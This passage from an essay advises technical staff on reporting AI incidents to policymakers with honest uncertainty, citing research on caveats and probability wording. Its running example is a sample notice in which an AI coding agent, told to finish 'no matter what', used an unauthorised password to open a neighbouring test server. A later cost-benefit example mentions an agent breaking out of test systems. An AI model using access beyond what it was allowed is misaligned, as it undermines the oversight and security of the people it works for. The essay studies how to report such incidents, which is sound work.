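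> During routine testing, a brief configuration issue gave an AI agent limited access to an internal server. The issue did not affect customers, and we have resolved it.

The notice presents one possible cause as fact and omits the number of runs and the instruction to the agent. "Resolved" is also premature if staff don't know how the agent got the password. A more faithful notice might read:

Technical staff can separate what they observed from what they inferred and what they do not know, as in this sample security notice dated 9 March: "On 2 March, an AI coding agent used a password that nobody meant it to have in three of 200 test runs and opened a neighbouring test server, which held no customer data. Staff had given the agent a hard repair task and told it to finish no matter what. They have not repeated the test without that instruction. Staff infer that there is about a 70% chance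 that the agent found the password in an old log file. Two investigators separately estimated 60% and 80%, because the agent opened that file just before using the password in two of the three runs. Otherwise, an engineer's script probably gave it the password by mistake. The estimate is shaky because it rests on three runs and nobody has yet checked the script's records. Staff do not know whether the agent would do this in customers' systems. They are still recovering logs from a second machine, and the count of three could rise. The company paid for the investigation, and its own security staff carried it out. Its lawyers and press office edited this notice and removed one technical detail that could help attackers. Nobody outside the company has seen the logs. The company will publish the next update on 23 March, even if nothing has changed."

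The 23 March update can report eleven runs as an ordinary revision because readers already know which logs were missing on 9 March. The notice also describes the agent's actions in the past tense. *Generics in science communication* reports that people consider past-tense findings more credible than general claims such as "agents misuse passwords", and are less inclined to generalise from the past-tense version.

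Most policymakers won't read the whole notice, so its authors should also write the sentence they expect a staffer to repeat:

> An AI agent told to finish no matter what used an off-limits password in three of 200 test runs.

The key caveat describes the subject of the sentence, so a staffer would have to rewrite the claim to remove it. In the health news trial, four out of five stories dropped a separate statement about cause, which suggests that a caveat is easier to lose when it has its own sentence. The short version leaves out the log-file theory because giving an uncertain cause without its probability would do more harm in a memo than giving no cause.

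Before publishing, technical staff could give the notice to a colleague, ask them to explain it to another, and see what the second colleague writes down. They could do the same with a chatbot's summary. These checks take an hour or less and would catch some of the most likely distortions, though the staff's colleagues know more about AI than most aides do.

The advice behind the notice does not all have equally good support:

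| Advice | Support |
|---|---|
| Give a count or range instead of "there is some uncertainty" | Experiments on the public by van der Bles and colleagues |
| Print a number beside any probability word | Experiments on the public by Budescu and colleagues and others |
| Use the past tense for findings | Experimental, from *Generics in science communication* |
| Explain in plain words how good the evidence is | Experiments by Holst and colleagues, though many people still misunderstood |
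| Warn that the findings may change | Experiments with announcements about vaccines |
| Build the main caveat into the claim | Indirect, from health news |
| Separate what staff observed, inferred and don't know | Practitioners' judgement, from accident investigation |
| State probability and confidence separately | Mainly practitioners' judgement, in ICD 203 and the IPCC's guidance |
| Name who paid for and edited the account | Practitioners' judgement, common in science |
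| Date the next update | Practitioners' judgement |

A research team could test the complete notice against the company's short one on legislative aides quite cheaply.

### Caveats as an excuse for delay

Advocates may object that opponents of regulation will quote only the "Unknown" paragraph. Budescu and colleagues note that some critics of the IPCC used uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether, and tobacco companies did much the same with research on cancer.

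The experiments partly support this worry, because admitting uncertainty sometimes made people less favourable or less inclined to use the evidence. But some of that caution is justified, since people should rely less on weak evidence.

Including caveats may make sceptical readers easier to reach. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that included uncertainties. People who were sceptical or neutral about the topic trusted the balanced messages more, while supporters trusted both about equally. However, these experiments measured the reactions of sincere readers, and a lobbyist who wants to delay a bill can quote a report's weakest line even if they trust the report.

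Technical staff can show policymakers whether the uncertainty affects the decision. Suppose a rule requiring developers to log their test systems costs $5 million a year and would prevent a loss of $100 million if an agent broke out. Ignoring other benefits, the rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of a break-out is above 5%. If evaluators put the chance between 10% and 40%, their disagreement is no reason to wait, because the whole range is above 5%. If their range is 1% to 40%, waiting might be reasonable, and they should say how long a test would take to narrow the range.

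Legislators have to decide how much they would pay to avoid a loss, but technical staff can tell them which unknowns could change that decision. Giving the date of the next update also helps, because an opponent who asks to wait for more evidence then has to explain why the committee should wait beyond that date.

Staff can also overdo their caveats. The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines* reports that messages stressing uncertainty about vaccines made people see them as riskier, less willing to get vaccinated, and less trusting of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. An incident notice that lists every conceivable unknown could similarly make a well-established finding look doubtful. In the password case, the notice should mention the missing logs and the untested instruction, because either could change what a legislator does,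 but not the remote possibility that all 200 logs are forgeries.
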